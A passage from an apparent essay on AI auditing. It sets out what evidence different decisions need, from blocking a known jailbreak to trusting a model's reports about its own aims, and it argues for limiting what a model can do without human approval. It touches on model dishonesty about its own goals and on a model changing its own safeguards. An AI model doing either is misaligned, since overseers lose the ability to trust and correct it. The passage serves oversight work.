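| Delay a release or retrain a model | One confirmed serious fault |
| Block a known jailbreak | The prompt that works, and tests on variations of it |
| Tell an applicant why a model refused a mortgage | A faithful explanation of that one answer |
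| Trust a model's reports about its own aims | Assurance that it is honest on that subject |
| Let a model act alone where one failure would be catastrophic | Assurance that the failure can't happen, or a credible and very low estimate of the risk |

For the first two decisions, a targeted search can be enough even if it misses most of the problems. The mortgage case comes from Amodei, who notes that the law requires such decisions to be explainable, which rules out opaque models for some uses. This requires explaining the decision for each applicant, but not the whole model.

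The last two decisions depend on the absence of a fault, and a clean audit by current methods can't establish that. Developers can sometimes do without this assurance by limiting what the model can do. If it can't move money or change its own safeguards without a person's approval, a fault the audit missed is less likely to be catastrophic. Xandra applied the same principle when it hardened programs in the 2016 final.
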